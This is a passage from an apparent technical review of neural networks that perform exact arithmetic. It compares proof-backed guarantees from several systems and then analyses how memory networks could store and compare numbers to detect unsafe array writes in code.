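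Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, guarantees correct results by limiting what each step can read. It lays out the numbers in a grid, as on paper, and a network reads an image of three cells at a time. In column addition, these are two digits and a carry, and the network outputs a digit, a new carry and the next operation. Two cells that hold a digit or a blank, with or without a carry, give 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 views. All its procedures, including multiplication and division, need 2,446 in total. Ordinary code writes down the output and moves to the next cells, and nothing else passes from one step to the next. A network that gets all 2,446 views right gets every calculation right, however long the numbers. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and then checked the network on each view.

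He also proved that no such check exists if a step can read the steps before it, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, some network passes them all but fails on a longer calculation. Frontier models' scores on long sums are strong evidence of reliability, but the scores alone cannot guarantee it.

The certificate applies only to the device that ran the check, because rounding differs between devices. On the laptop he tested, the right output scored at least 3.02 higher than the next-highest output on the network's internal scale, so shifts of up to half that amount do not change the result. The Lean proof does not cover the code that moves the view, but that code checks at every step that the view is one of the 2,446.

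In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that move around a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. The training data record what a correct procedure read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. After training on 250 recordings of decimal addition with numbers of at most three digits, the best networks added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. The best networks for multiplication trained on numbers of at most five digits and multiplied 1,000-digit numbers. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes 50,070,010 correct steps in a row.

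Even this doesn't prove that the network is correct on 5,001-digit numbers. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty procedures that match every recording within the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. They also proved that, for procedures of this kind in general, no algorithm can determine how long the test numbers must be to rule out such faults. They therefore extracted a small table of rules from each of several trained networks and proved that each table matches the correct procedure for numbers of any length. The proof applies to a network only if the network's internal state always stays close enough to the table's, which the experiments support but do not prove.

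*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that neural networks can learn exact binary addition by gradient descent. The training examples are local rules for single bits and carries. Forty of them cover the addition of two 10-bit numbers, although there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible pairs. After training, a network's prediction for each bit, averaged over random starting values, falls on the right side of zero. Averaging the outputs of enough networks and rounding therefore gives the right result for every input with high probability. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks with two layers, and it covers one length at a time, so longer numbers require a new network.

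| | What the guarantee covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsenvand | Integers of any length | All 2,446 views pass on the device, and the surrounding code is correct |
| Papazov and colleagues | Numbers of any length, for the extracted rules | For the network itself, its state must stay close to the rules |
| Back de Luca and colleagues | All numbers of one fixed length, with high probability | Infinitely wide networks and enough of them to average |

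In all of these, the networks were trained on the individual steps. A memory network on s-bAbI is trained only on a label for each write, and it also has to find the numbers before it can compute with them.

### Fitting a module to a memory network

A memory network with an arithmetic unit would need to store numbers outside its embeddings. The simplest way is to store the number on each line as a plain quantity n_i in that line's slot, beside the address and content vectors. The slot for `char a[24];` would hold 24, and the slot for `int i = 30;` would hold 30. A line with two numbers, such as `a[3] = 5;`, would need two number entries or two slots. The words would still go into the embeddings so that the network could find the right line by its variable name.

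The read then has to fetch one number. MemN2N's read would return the weighted average Σ p_i n_i, so a small amount of attention on the wrong line distorts the result. Suppose the network puts a weight of 0.9 on the correct length, 24, and 0.1 on a line that contains 99. The read returns 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 99 = 31.5, and the network then classifies an unsafe write at index 30 as safe.

The attention weights must be accurate enough to distinguish a safe index from an unsafe one, even when they differ by only one. In a 24-cell array, index 23 is safe and index 24 is not, so the total error of the two reads must stay below one half. With numbers up to 99, a stray weight can add an error of up to 99 times its own size, so stray attention must stay below about 0.5%. MemN2N's printed traces often show attention that sharp on the last hop, but seldom on the first.

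Storing quantities would help with the test that Sestili and colleagues imagined, in which every number in the program grows by 1,000. The attention weights add up to 1, so if they all fall on lines with numbers, every read grows by exactly 1,000 and the difference between length and index stays the same. But if lines without a number hold 0, a stray weight of 1% on one of them turns an index of 1,030 into 1,019.7, which seems to fit in an array of 1,024 cells. Without the added 1,000, the same stray weight would turn 30 into 29.7, which is still too large for an array of 24 cells.

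Choosing a single slot would avoid all of these problems, but a hard choice blocks the gradient. The 2014 memory network had this limitation and relied on marked supporting facts. A generator like s-bAbI's could presumably mark the line that sets each value. Another option is training with soft weights and gradually hardening them. Papazov and colleagues used this method for their networks' internal transitions by adding a penalty of 1 − Σ p_i², which is 0.18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and zero when one weight is 1. Once the weights were nearly all 0 or 1, they replaced each set with its largest entry. Nobody has shown that this works for finding lines in a program. Sketchpad avoids the problem because ordinary code decides which cells the network receives.

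Finally, the network needs a way to pick the operation. A tautological write always needs a comparison of length and index, so a designer could connect two reads directly to a unit like the Neural Status Register. Lines such as `i++;` require an addition first, and because MemN2N never rewrites its slots, the network would have to carry the result along with the state from hop to hop. The NALU's gate often picks the wrong path, so it would be safer to select the operation from the symbols in the code, as Trask and colleagues' LSTM did for their programs. For a conditional write, the network must also determine which assignments can reach the write, which no arithmetic unit does.

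Mistry and colleagues list the uses that others had found for the NALU and its additive path, including predicting vehicle paths, counting cells in images and estimating how long programs take to run. Most of these uses attach the unit to a recurrent or convolutional network. Mistry and colleagues include Sestili and colleagues' idea as a suggestion, and none of the systems they list is a memory network. The closest is a model for forming analogies that Wu and others published in 2020, in which additive units take the output of an attention step and add and subtract embeddings rather than numbers.
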